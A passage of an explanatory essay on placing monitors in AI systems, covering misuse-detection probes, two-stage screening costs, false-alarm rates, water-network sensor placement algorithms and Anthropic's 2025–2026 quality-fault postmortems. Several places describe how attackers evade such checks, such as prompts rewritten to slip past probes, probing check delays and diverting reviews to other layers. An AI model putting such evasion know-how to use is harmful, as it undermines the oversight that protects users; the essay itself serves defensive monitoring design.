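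| Check on long prompts | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe with 20 components, highest score for each | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Selected probe, highest average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging scores over several hundred thousand tokens dilutes a single harmful request until it no longer stands out. Taking the highest single score preserves the request but makes false alarms more likely, because a long harmless prompt has many more chances to contain one high-scoring token. The selected probe avoids both problems by averaging scores over short windows, weighting each token by how relevant it seems, and then taking the highest average.

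Over all the test sets, the selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini, the error was lower than for either alone. Some combinations had a lower error than Gemini at about a fiftieth of its cost, though the uncertainty in these comparisons is large.

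Google has since put probes into Gemini products. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

### What a two-stage design costs and catches

A two-stage design has a simple cost formula. If the screen costs $c_1$, the full check costs $c_2$ and the screen escalates a share $e$ of traffic, the total is $c_1 + e\,c_2$. Suppose the screen adds 1% to the cost of running the model, the full check would add 50% if it read everything, and the screen escalates 5% of traffic. Then the total is

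$$0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.50 = 0.035,$$

or 3.5% of the cost of running the model.

An attack is blocked only if both stages flag it. If the screen escalates 95% of attacks and the full check recognizes 98% of those, the pair catches $0.95 \times 0.98$, or about 93%. Even a perfect full check would raise this only to 95%, because it never reads the attacks that the screen has let through. The cheap stage therefore limits the whole system, and improving it usually matters more:

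| Design | Added cost | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Screen escalates 5% of traffic and 95% of attacks | 3.5% | 93.1% |
| The same screen with a perfect full check | 3.5% | 95.0% |
| Screen escalates 10% of traffic and 99% of attacks | 6.0% | 97.0% |
| Full check on all traffic | 50% | 98.0% |

The full check in a two-stage design removes false alarms and adds a few misses, unlike an extra gate in the stacks discussed earlier. Correlated errors also matter less. If the full check alone would catch 98% of all attacks, the pair catches between 93% and 95%, however much the two stages' misses overlap.

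For the same reason, developers can set the screen to flag far more than they would block. Cunningham and colleagues' probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, but the system refused only 0.05%. If the probe had blocked everything it flagged, users would have seen more than a hundred times as many refusals.

Zhang's rules would make a poor screen. They caught 6% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a system that ran its full check only on actions they flagged could catch at most 6%, however good that check was. The rules could still be useful alongside a classifier if either could stop an action on its own. The classifier could then still catch attacks the rules missed, and the rules' only drawback would be their false alarms.

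Escalation also takes time, and this matters more for agents than for chatbots. Pramod and colleagues counted the messages from an agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the attacker's goal. The median was ten when users had split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts, but only two when instructions arrived through a tool. If the full check takes longer than that and the agent doesn't wait for the result, the check will finish only after the attack has succeeded.

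### False alarms when misuse is rare

Even a very accurate check produces mostly false alarms if misuse is rare enough. Suppose 100 of every million exchanges are misuse. A first screen flags 95 of these, along with 5% of the harmless exchanges, or about 50,000. A full check then reads the flagged exchanges and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. The result is about 500 false alarms and at most 95 real cases.

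| | Misuse blocked | Harmless exchanges blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Screen and full check | 93 | 500 | 16% |

The full check gives up two cases of misuse and spares about 49,500 harmless exchanges. Most of the remaining blocks are still mistakes, and if misuse were ten times rarer, only about 2% would be correct. The correct share is called precision. With a share $\pi$ of misuse, a share $r$ of misuse flagged and a share $f$ of harmless exchanges flagged, it is

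$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Benchmarks tend to understate the share of alarms that would be false in real use, because they contain far more misuse than real traffic does. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors on agent runs of which 8.1% were harmful. A language-model judge caught 95.4% of these and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the rest, so about 60% of its alarms were correct. If only one run in a thousand were harmful, a judge with the same error rates would be correct in under 2% of its alarms. A set of fixed rules caught 86% of harmful runs but also flagged 78% of harmless ones. Only 8.9% of its alarms were correct, hardly better than the 8.1% expected from picking runs at random.

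The usual summary scores don't show how many false alarms a detector will raise when attacks are rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector scored 0.879 for ranking attacks above harmless runs, where 0.5 is chance. When attacks made up 2% of runs, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every attack it caught. At 0.1%, it would raise about 250. The share of alarms that were correct also depended on which harmless runs were in the test, because several detectors were more likely to flag harmless runs that resembled attacks than ordinary ones.

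*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict misconduct before it happens and measures their precision at a misuse rate of 8%. No model met the benchmark's lenient standard of at least 70% precision with at most a quarter of cases missed.

Pramod and colleagues report recall with the false alarm rate held below 10%. They avoid F1, a common score that combines precision and recall, because it changes with the share of misuse in the test. Their measure makes monitors easier to compare, but 10% is 200 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's latest system, and a monitor that does well at one rate may do badly at the other.

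A developer still has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each attack caught. When Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds, they gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate. These weights apply to rates, and harmless prompts far outnumber attacks, so a single missed attack can still count for more than a single false alarm. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the weighting treats a missed attack as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

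As with gates at hand-offs, an alarm that halts the whole task has to raise fewer false alarms than one that does not. This is hard with agents, because each run gives a monitor many chances to be wrong. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a monitor set to flag 5% of harmless tool calls flagged 59% of runs. The figure would have been about 69% if the flags had been independent, but they tended to fall in the same runs. If a single flag stops the agent, the developer has to set the threshold by the share of runs it would halt.

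## Water-network sensors: placement when the source is unknown

Engineers who protect drinking water have almost no past attacks to learn from, and a contaminant could enter at any of thousands of points in the pipes. But they have accurate simulators, so they can calculate how well a set of sensors would work against each possible contamination. This makes water networks a good setting for studying placement when nobody knows where the next failure will begin.

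### The competition and its four scores

*The Battle of the Water Sensor Networks (BWSN)* (Ostfeld, Uber and colleagues, 2008) describes a competition held at a symposium in Cincinnati in August 2006. Researchers and practicing engineers submitted fifteen designs, each placing 5 and then 20 sensors in two real networks that the organizers had altered to disguise them. One network had 126 nodes (mostly pipe junctions) and the other had 12,523.

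In the basic version, someone injects a contaminant at one node for two hours, with every node and starting time equally likely. The sensors detect any trace of it, and nobody drinks contaminated water after the alarm. Other versions lengthened the injection to ten hours, delayed the response by three hours, or had two injections at once. The organizers scored each placement on four measures:

- the average time until the first alarm
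- the average number of people affected before the alarm
- the average volume of contaminated water consumed before the alarm
- the share of contaminations detected

The first three averages covered only the contaminations that a placement detected, so they conflicted with the fourth. Suppose a sensor detects one of two contaminations after an hour and misses the other, so the average time is one hour. Adding a second sensor that detects the other after nine hours improves the placement but worsens its time score, because the average rises to five hours.

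The results for five sensors on the small network show the same conflict:

| How the team chose its sensors | Average time to alarm | People affected | Contaminations detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering judgment | 391 minutes | 142 | 23.7% |
| Facility-location model | 542 minutes | 140 | 60.9% |
| Greedy selection | 842 minutes | 181 | 75.6% |
| Randomized search | 1,068 minutes | 258 | 80.1% |

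The engineers' placement had the fastest average alarm in the competition but missed three quarters of the contaminations. An AI team can mislead itself in the same way if it reports average detection time only for the failures it detects, because switching off a monitor that finds slow, hidden faults will improve that average.

The organizers left out the misses because many injections at the edge of a network produce a small plume that never reaches a sensor. If each of these counted as undetected until the end of the simulation, they would dominate the average detection time and favor designs with sensors on the outskirts. The number of people affected doesn't have this problem, because a small plume harms few people even if nobody detects it. Ostfeld and colleagues acknowledge that it would have been better to include the misses in that measure.

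Some conflict remains even when the misses count. In *Efficient Sensor Placement Optimization for Securing Large Water Distribution Networks*, Krause, Leskovec and colleagues (2008) placed 20 sensors in the large network with different aims:

| Aim | Contaminations detected | Reduction in people affected |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the most people | 34% | 83% |
| Detect the most contaminations | 45% | 50% |
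| Balance the two | 42% | 78% |

Most injections affect only a few nodes and a few spread through much of the network, but the detection score counts them all equally. The balanced placement loses little on either measure, so a compromise is worth looking for before choosing one goal over the other.

The organizers named no winner, because most of the good placements were better on one measure and worse on another. They counted how often a team's placement was nondominated, meaning that no other placement was at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Krause's team had the highest count, 26 out of 30.

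Placing sensors where water demand was highest worked poorly. With five sensors on the large network, this rule detected 10.3% of contaminations, compared with 25.9% for greedy selection, and it did worse on the other three measures too. Krause and colleagues found that choosing nodes by population, water flow or pipe diameter was hardly better than choosing at random. Busy nodes may often receive the same water, which would make a second sensor there redundant. I would be equally wary of putting AI monitors on the busiest services by default.

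### Diminishing returns and the 63% guarantee

Krause and colleagues score a placement by the harm it prevents. Let $\pi_i(t)$ be the harm from contamination $i$ if the alarm sounds at time $t$, and $\pi_i(\infty)$ the harm if it never sounds. If $P(i)$ is the probability of contamination $i$ and $T(A,i)$ is the time at which the sensors in set $A$ detect it, the expected reduction in harm is

$$R(A) = \sum_i P(i)\,\bigl[\pi_i(\infty) - \pi_i(T(A,i))\bigr].$$

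A missed contamination adds nothing to this score, and an extra sensor can never lower it. The score also has diminishing returns, a property that mathematicians call submodularity. If $A$ is part of a larger set $B$, then adding a sensor $s$ to $A$ helps at least as much as adding it to $B$:

$$R(A \cup \{s\}) - R(A) \;\ge\; R(B \cup \{s\}) - R(B).$$

Suppose six contaminations, numbered 1 to 6, are equally likely and equally harmful. Sensor X detects 1, 2, 4 and 5, sensor Y detects 1, 2 and 3, and sensor Z detects 4, 5 and 6. Sensor Y detects three contaminations on its own but adds only number 3 if X is already in place.

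Greedy selection repeatedly adds whichever sensor helps most at that point. With two sensors to place, it chooses X first and then Y or Z, and that pair detects five contaminations. The best pair, Y and Z, detects all six. Choosing X first was a mistake, but diminishing returns limit how many detections can be lost to such mistakes.

To see why, let OPT be the score of the best $k$ sensors. At any stage, adding all of those sensors to the current set would bring the score up to at least OPT. Because returns diminish, at least one of them would close at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap by itself, and the greedy choice is at least as good as that one. Each choice therefore leaves at most $1 - 1/k$ of the gap, and after $k$ choices

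$$\text{OPT} - R(A) \;\le\; \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{k} \text{OPT} \;\le\; \frac{\text{OPT}}{e}.$$

Greedy selection therefore achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved this in 1978. The guarantee is 75% for two sensors and 64% for twenty. It also covers AgentSoV's log-determinant rule if the score is shifted to start at zero.

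Greedy selection usually does much better than its guarantee, and a developer can check this afterwards. No set of $k$ sensors can score more than the current score plus the $k$ largest gains that unused sensors would each add. In the example, X and Y detect five contaminations and the only remaining sensor would add one, so no pair can detect more than six, and the greedy pair achieves at least 83% of the optimum. With 20 sensors on the large network, this check showed that greedy selection achieved at least 95% of the optimum for contaminated water and at least 80% for detection time.

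These percentages measure harm prevented, and a placement can look much worse when judged by the harm that remains. On the small network, ten greedily chosen sensors lowered the average number of people affected from 899.7 to 91.3. Krause and colleagues proved that no placement of ten sensors could lower it below 73.8. The greedy placement therefore achieved at least about 98% of the possible reduction, but it may have left up to 24% more people affected than the best placement would. Krause and colleagues also proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee to keep the remaining harm within a fixed multiple of the minimum unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

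### Using greedy selection on an AI system

Simulating all 3.6 million injections in the large network would have taken one computer about 170 days, but twenty desktop computers finished in about nine days. Krause and colleagues recorded when each sensor would detect each injection and how much harm would have occurred by then. They could then score any placement in a fraction of a second without running another simulation.

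An AI developer could do something similar by injecting each fault once with every monitor switched on and recording when each alarm sounds. These records would be enough to compare sets of monitors but not sets of gates, because a gate changes later steps in the run, and a recording made without the gate doesn't include those changes.

The assumption of diminishing returns also fails when two checks only work together. In Anthropic's two-stage design, the full check reads only what the screen escalates, so it catches nothing without the screen. If the screen can't block anything itself, neither check adds value alone, and greedy selection may reject both. A developer should treat such a pair as a single item with their combined resource use.

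When checks differ in cost, two obvious versions of greedy selection can fail arbitrarily badly, according to Stanford SNAP's course notes *Outbreak Detection in Networks*. The first ignores cost, so it may spend a whole budget of 10 on one check that prevents a loss of 10, when ten other checks costing 1 each would prevent a loss of 9 apiece. The second picks the check with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, so it may spend 1 on a check that prevents a loss of 2 and have too little left for one that costs 10 and prevents a loss of 10.

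*Cost-effective Outbreak Detection in Networks* (Leskovec, Krause and colleagues, 2007) solves this by running both versions and keeping the better result. This guarantees at least half of 63%, or about 32%, of the optimum. The method is also about 700 times as fast as plain greedy selection. A sensor's added benefit can only shrink as others join the set, so the program recalculates the most promising candidates first and can usually ignore the rest.

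### Planning for the worst case

All of this assumes that every injection point is equally likely. A saboteur who knows where the sensors are will pick a point they don't cover. Krause and colleagues therefore also scored placements by the smallest reduction in harm over all injections:

$$R_w(A) = \min_i R(A,i).$$

On the large network, a single missed injection makes this score zero, and detecting every injection would take more than 2,000 sensors. They therefore considered only injections that reach at least 500 nodes, which 23 well-placed sensors can detect.

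Even 50 sensors chosen for the best average score left the worst-case score at zero. Sensors chosen for the worst case raised it to 40% with 23 sensors and 60% with 50. In this network, their average score was almost as high as that of sensors chosen for the average, though there is no general reason to expect that.

Greedy selection can fail if a developer applies it directly to the worst-case score. Suppose a developer can buy two of three monitors to detect two possible faults, P and Q. If both monitors detect the same fault, only the better result counts.

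| Monitor | Loss prevented if P occurs | Loss prevented if Q occurs | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 1 |

X and Y each have a worst-case score of zero, so greedy selection picks Z first. Adding either X or Y to Z leaves the worst-case score at 1, whereas X and Y together would raise it to 10. Returns increase here because Y adds nothing on its own but adds 10 once X is in place. Greedy selection would still reach a worst-case score of only 1 if X and Y each prevented a loss of a million.

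To get the results above, Krause and colleagues replaced each reduction $R$ with $1 - e^{-R/\tau}$ and maximized the average. This gives much more weight to contaminations for which $R$ is still small. With $\tau = 0.1$, raising a reduction from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.63 to the transformed score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.0002. Greedy selection works on the average because it has diminishing returns, but the average only approximates the worst case.

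### SATURATE

*Robust Submodular Observation Selection* (Krause, McMahan and colleagues, 2008) addresses the worst case directly. Its Submodular Saturation algorithm, or SATURATE, turns the worst-case problem into a series of problems that greedy selection can handle. Suppose there are $m$ possible faults, and let $F_i(A)$ be the loss that a set of monitors $A$ prevents if fault $i$ occurs.

1. Choose a target $c$ halfway between a level known to be achievable and one that may be too high.
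2. Cap the score for each fault at $c$, so that preventing more than $c$ earns no credit, and take the average:

$$\bar F_c(A) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \min\{F_i(A),\, c\}.$$

3. Add monitors greedily until this average equals $c$, which can happen only when every fault has reached the target.
4. If this took more monitors than the limit allows, lower the upper level to $c$. Otherwise keep the placement and raise the lower level to $c$.
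5. Repeat until the two levels almost meet.

Because of the cap, once the placement reaches the target for one fault, only progress on the others can raise the average. The capped average also keeps diminishing returns, unlike the minimum.

In the example with X, Y and Z, the search starts with the range 0 to 10 and first tries a target of 5. X and Y each raise the capped average by 2.5, while Z raises it by 1. Greedy selection chooses X and then Y, and the average reaches 5 within the budget. Targets of 7.5, 8.75 and so on also succeed, and the search ends near 10 with X and Y. With a budget of one monitor, it would end near 1 with Z.

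The formal guarantee allows some overspending. If the scores are whole numbers, SATURATE matches the best worst case that $k$ monitors could achieve, but may use up to $\alpha k$ monitors, where

$$\alpha = 1 + \ln\Bigl(\max_s \sum_i F_i(\{s\})\Bigr).$$

In the example, the largest sum is 10, so the guarantee requires an $\alpha$ of about 3.3, which permits up to six monitors where two would be enough. Krause, McMahan and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can have a better guarantee unless NP-complete problems have efficient solutions. A developer with a fixed budget can set $\alpha$ to 1, as in the example, but loses the guarantee.

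In *Sensor Placement for Outbreak Detection in Computer Security*, the same four researchers also applied SATURATE to networks in which sensors fail by accident or because an attacker has tampered with them. The method treats each possible loss of sensors as another case that the placement has to withstand. An AI developer could include a case in which every judge built on the same language model fails at once. The method would then favor placements that still work without those judges.

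### Three layers with unequal costs

Suppose an AI system has three layers, A, B and C, in which an uncaught failure causes a loss of 1, 2 and 20 respectively. The developer has three units of checking, and each unit halves the loss from a failure in its layer. Nobody knows which layer will fail.

| Units on A, B, C | Loss if A fails | Loss if B fails | Loss if C fails | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
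| 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 0, 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Uniform coverage has four times the worst-case loss of putting every unit on C, so not knowing which layer will fail isn't enough to justify it. If a failure would do equal damage in every layer, as in the worked example at the start, uniform coverage has the lowest worst-case loss, because any other placement leaves a layer with no check. With three layers and three units that halve losses, uniform coverage remains the best only if the least damaging failure would do at least half as much damage as the most damaging one.

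In this example, the developer can find the best placement by always giving the next unit to the layer with the largest remaining loss. A fourth unit would go to C and a fifth to B, leaving losses of 1, 1 and 1.25. As the budget grows, this rule makes the remaining losses roughly equal, which usually requires putting very different amounts of effort into each layer.

The result depends on what "worst case" means. The water study maximized the smallest reduction in harm. By that measure, uniform coverage is the best placement here, because it prevents at least 0.5 whichever layer fails, while three units on C prevent nothing if A fails. But the developer would then be protecting a layer that can never lose more than 1 and accepting a possible loss of 10 elsewhere. The large water network seemed to need more than 2,000 sensors because the study used this measure. A developer who wants to limit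 the largest remaining loss instead can use SATURATE with $F_i$ defined as 20 minus the remaining loss.

If the three checks on C are so similar that they count as only 1.5 independent ones, the loss from a failure there is $20 \times 0.5^{1.5}$, or about 7.1. That is still below 10, but the advantage over uniform coverage is much smaller.

Planning for the worst case can also increase the average loss. If A causes 90% of failures, B 9% and C 1%, the expected loss per failure is 0.64 with uniform coverage and about 1.11 with all units on C. If A and B are equally likely to fail, concentrating on C has the lower expected loss once C causes more than about 9% of failures. A developer who can't estimate the probabilities exactly may still know enough to choose, since it is often easier to judge whether C's share is above or below 9% than to estimate it exactly.

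### Random placement against an attacker

SATURATE protects against an attacker who knows exactly where the checks are. If the developer can hide their location, one check can protect several layers. Suppose three layers are equally valuable, and a single check catches every attack on the layer where it runs. If the check always runs on the same layer, an attacker who has observed it attacks a different one and is never caught. If the developer picks a layer at random for each request, the check catches a third of attacks, even when the attacker knows the odds.

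Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using this idea in 2007. A program called ARMOR helped them randomize when they set up checkpoints on the roads into the airport and which terminals dog teams patrolled. It treats security as a game in which the attacker first watches the police and then picks a target. The police can therefore cover valuable targets more often without following a pattern that an attacker could exploit.

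Giving each layer equal odds of being checked would be a serious mistake if an undetected attack caused a loss of 1 at layer A, 2 at B and 20 at C. An attack on C would escape two thirds of the time, for an average loss of 13.3. The best odds are 10 in 11 for C, 1 in 11 for B and zero for A. An attack on either B or C then causes an average loss of about 1.8, so the attacker gains nothing by switching between them. Always checking C would allow a loss of 2 from an attack on B, so random placement helps only slightly when one layer matters much more than the others.

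An attacker must also be unable to tell where the check will run next. If the check adds a noticeable delay, an attacker could send harmless requests until the delay disappears from the layer they want to attack. Being caught must have a consequence. If the check catches a third of attempts, an attacker who can try three times without losing the account has a 96% chance of getting through at least once.

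Random placement has no advantage against accidental faults, because where a software bug occurs doesn't depend on where the checks are. When all three layers are equally likely to fail, a check in a fixed layer and a check in a random layer both catch a third of the failures on average.

### Learning from the failures found

A developer who starts with no estimate can also move the checks as evidence comes in. The danger is that reviewers will find no failures in layers they don't check. Suppose a team can review 100 cases a week and begins with 70 in layer A, 30 in B and none in C. Reviewers would find a failure in 2% of cases in each of A and B, and in 4% of cases in C.

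In an average week, the team finds 1.4 failures in A, 0.6 in B and none in C. If it divides the next week's reviews in proportion to the failures found, it again assigns 70 to A, 30 to B and none to C. A appears more than twice as unreliable as B only because the team looks there more often, and C appears perfect because the team never looks there. Dividing failures by the number of reviews corrects the comparison between A and B, but the team still has no data on C.

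A minimum number of reviews in every layer solves this, though slowly. With ten reviews a week in C, the team has a 66% chance of finding nothing in the first week. After ten weeks, the chance of having found nothing is below 2%, and the team can expect about four failures in 100 reviews.

The minimum should be higher where failures do more harm. If the team reviews $n$ randomly chosen cases and finds no failure, it can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below $3/n$. After 100 clean reviews, the rate could still be as high as 3%. If each failure causes a loss of 20, the expected loss could then be 0.6 per case. A layer with a known failure rate of 2% and a loss of 1 per failure has an expected loss of only 0.02 per case. The team would need 3,000 clean reviews to show that the layer with the more harmful failures loses no more than that.

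Adaptive placement can also help an attacker, who might cause easy-to-trigger failures in A to draw reviews away from C. The minimum limits this, and choosing cases for review at random makes review harder to avoid.

Fault injection can help a team interpret a clean record. If the team plants 20 faults in a layer and its reviewers find five, the reviewers are probably missing about three quarters of the real faults too. If they have found three real faults, that would suggest about twelve in total. The actual number could easily be higher, because injected faults are often easier to detect than real ones.

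## Anthropic's model-quality faults of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude began to complain that its answers had become worse. Anthropic did not know which layer was causing the problem, and eventually found three faults that had been active at the same time. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces all three to the serving system rather than to the model itself. In spring 2026, users complained about the coding agent Claude Code, and Anthropic again found three causes.

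### Three faults in the serving system

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. Customers reach it through Anthropic's own service or through Amazon's or Google's cloud.

The first fault was in routing. On 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for inputs of up to a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got repeated bad answers while most noticed nothing.

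The second fault was a configuration error on TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. The third fault occurred when new code for choosing the next token triggered a bug in the compiler, the program that translates the model's code into TPU instructions. The bug sometimes excluded the most probable token from the choice.

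| Fault | Layer | Start | Share of requests | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Routing | 5 August | 0.8%, later up to 16% (Sonnet 4) | Corrected routing, from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | TPU server configuration | 25 August | Not published | Rollback, complete on 2 September |
| Dropped tokens | Token selection and compiler | 25 or 26 August | Not published | Rollback on 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3) |

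The first signal was a rise in user complaints in early August, which Anthropic could not distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the routing fault began. The postmortem does not give a date for each diagnosis, but judging from the dates of the remedies, diagnosis took at most 30 days for the routing fault, 8 for the corrupted output, and 9 or 10 for the dropped tokens on Haiku 3.5.

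Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude 4.1 Opus* (2025) records a more ordinary fault, which began at 14:30 UTC on 4 September. The company had posted a notice by 14:51, and the error rate was back to normal at 15:15. A failed request produces an error code that a program can count, but a poor answer looks like any other successful request. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that alarms on error rates therefore miss poor answers, and recommends monitoring the outputs themselves, for instance their length and their similarity to earlier answers.

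### Rolling back one model at a time

Anthropic noticed the corrupted output early on in one model. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) reproduces a notice of 29 August in which the company blamed poor answers from Opus 4.1 on an update to its inference stack, the software that runs the model. It had already rolled back the update for Opus 4.1, then found the same problem in Opus 4. This was probably the second fault, since the dates and models match. Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted output until 2 September, five days after the problem ended on Opus 4.1.

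Something similar happened with the dropped tokens. Anthropic rolled back the new code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, but not for Opus 3 until 12 September, after users had reported problems with that model. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled the code back there too as a precaution.

When several models share a layer, a fault in that layer may affect more than the model where someone first notices it. Rolling back the shared layer for every model would have ended both faults sooner. It would also have removed harmless improvements from unaffected models, but Anthropic could have restored those after checking each model.

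### A workaround that hid another bug

The third fault's history goes back further, to December 2024, when engineers found that the TPU version of Claude occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, when the model should always choose it. They added a workaround.

The cause was a difference in rounding. The model calculates probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but for speed the compiler converts them to 32-bit numbers in some steps. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.4006 and 0.4010 are tied after rounding to 16 bits, but the second is higher at 32 bits. Different steps could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token could disappear.

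On 26 August 2025, Anthropic deployed a rewrite that corrected the rounding and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the approximate method the software used to find the most probable tokens quickly. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after the method, and on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools.

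Rolling back the rewrite presumably restored the workaround, which would have stopped the symptoms but left the bug in place. Anthropic removed the cause by switching to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient. The bug is a good example of what Reason calls a latent condition. Removing an old workaround can expose such a bug, so it is worth treating as a risky change even when the workaround's original purpose has gone.

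A monitor on the token selection step could have located the bug. Anthropic's test case gave correct results on ordinary processors, so a program could repeat the selection on those processors for a small sample of live requests and raise an alarm whenever the results differed.

### Why tests and staged releases missed the faults

Before releasing a change widely, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks, engineers tried out the model, and small "canary" groups received the change first. The benchmarks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a stray token breaks a line of code and the model repairs it two steps later, the user loses time but the benchmark still records a success.

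Differences between hardware platforms made the pattern harder to see. Misrouting peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service, but at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and below 0.0004% on Google's. The other two faults did not affect those clouds. Two customers who used the same model in the same week could therefore give contradictory but accurate accounts of it.

The overlap between the faults also made it hard to test a diagnosis by fixing one of them. On 29 August, Anthropic announced that it had rolled back the faulty update for Opus 4.1. Complaints rose sharply the same day because the load-balancing change had made the routing fault worse. Someone watching only the total number of complaints could easily have concluded that the rollback had failed.

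A staged release can stop a bad change only if something measures the damage in the first group. The load-balancing change was also hard to catch because it did damage only in combination with a routing error that had been live for 24 days, so it would have passed a test on correctly configured servers.

Anthropic's privacy controls also made the faults harder to reproduce. The controls protect users by restricting when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback.

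Anthropic said it would respond with monitors in several places. It added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process and developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working from broken implementations. It promised to run quality evaluations continuously on production systems, where they could catch routing errors that don't occur in a test environment. It also planned tools for investigating user reports while preserving privacy.

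### Claude Code in spring 2026

The next three faults arose in a different layer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, attributes them to changes in Claude Code and two related products. The company found no fault in the serving system or the API, through which programs send requests to the model.

| Change | Layer | Active | Days | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
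| Less reasoning by default | Product setting | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Reverted |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | Conversation history | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | Corrected |
| Limits on the length of replies | System prompt | 16 to 20 April | 4 | Reverted |

In the first change, Anthropic lowered Claude's default effort from high to medium because Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic knew from its own tests that this would make results slightly worse and waits much shorter, but it misjudged how much users would mind the loss of quality. A more accurate quality monitor would not have predicted their reaction.

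The second fault was a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the reasons for each edit stay available to it. To save computation, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. Instead, the program deleted it on every later turn, so the model no longer had the reasons for its actions and repeated itself. The deletions also made each request use more of the customer's allowance.

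The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and staff who used the product themselves. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. When Anthropic later asked Opus 4.7, a newer model, to review the faulty change along with the relevant code, it found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, which Anthropic already knew about, and the account doesn't include the model's false-alarm rate.

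The third change was an instruction to keep the model's final replies within 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no problem. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt (the standing instructions that Claude Code sends to the model) and ran broader evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

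Continuous tests of the serving system could have passed throughout, because the API did exactly what it was told when it received a request for medium effort or an instruction to discard old reasoning. The long delays in 2026 therefore show that monitoring the layer where the last faults occurred gives little protection against faults in the layer above, not that the monitors Anthropic had promised in 2025 failed.

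Anthropic put its new checks mostly at the product layer. It said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and continue to test the effect of individual lines. More of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code. It would also add a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might reduce the model's intelligence.

### How far user reports did the work

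Users were the first to report the problems in both years. In a September 2025 status log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked them for detailed reports that had helped it to "identify and isolate these bugs". In 2026 it said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples had ultimately made it possible to find and fix the problems. The broader evaluations found the effect of the length limits only after complaints had led to an investigation.

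According to *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), Stella Laurenzo filed an analysis in early April that covered 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 session files. Even an analysis this large could not reliably identify the cause from outside the company. StanAngeloff's *Issue* (2026), a forum post about the analysis, blamed February updates, but the earliest change Anthropic later acknowledged was on 4 March. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that one of the February changes hid the model's reasoning from the screen without altering the reasoning itself.

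Complaints also produce false alarms. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison found the August 2025 notice remarkable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. Users also accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 worse in 2023, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, and OpenAI denied having changed its models significantly after release. Investigating every wave of complaints would waste a lot of effort, but waiting for certainty would make a company as slow as Anthropic was.

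A calculation shows why the complaints became clear only at the end of August. Suppose users complain about 5% of normal answers and 50% of misrouted ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall complaint rate rises only from 5% to 5.4%, which is easy to mistake for normal weekly variation. With 16% misrouted, it rises to 12.2%.

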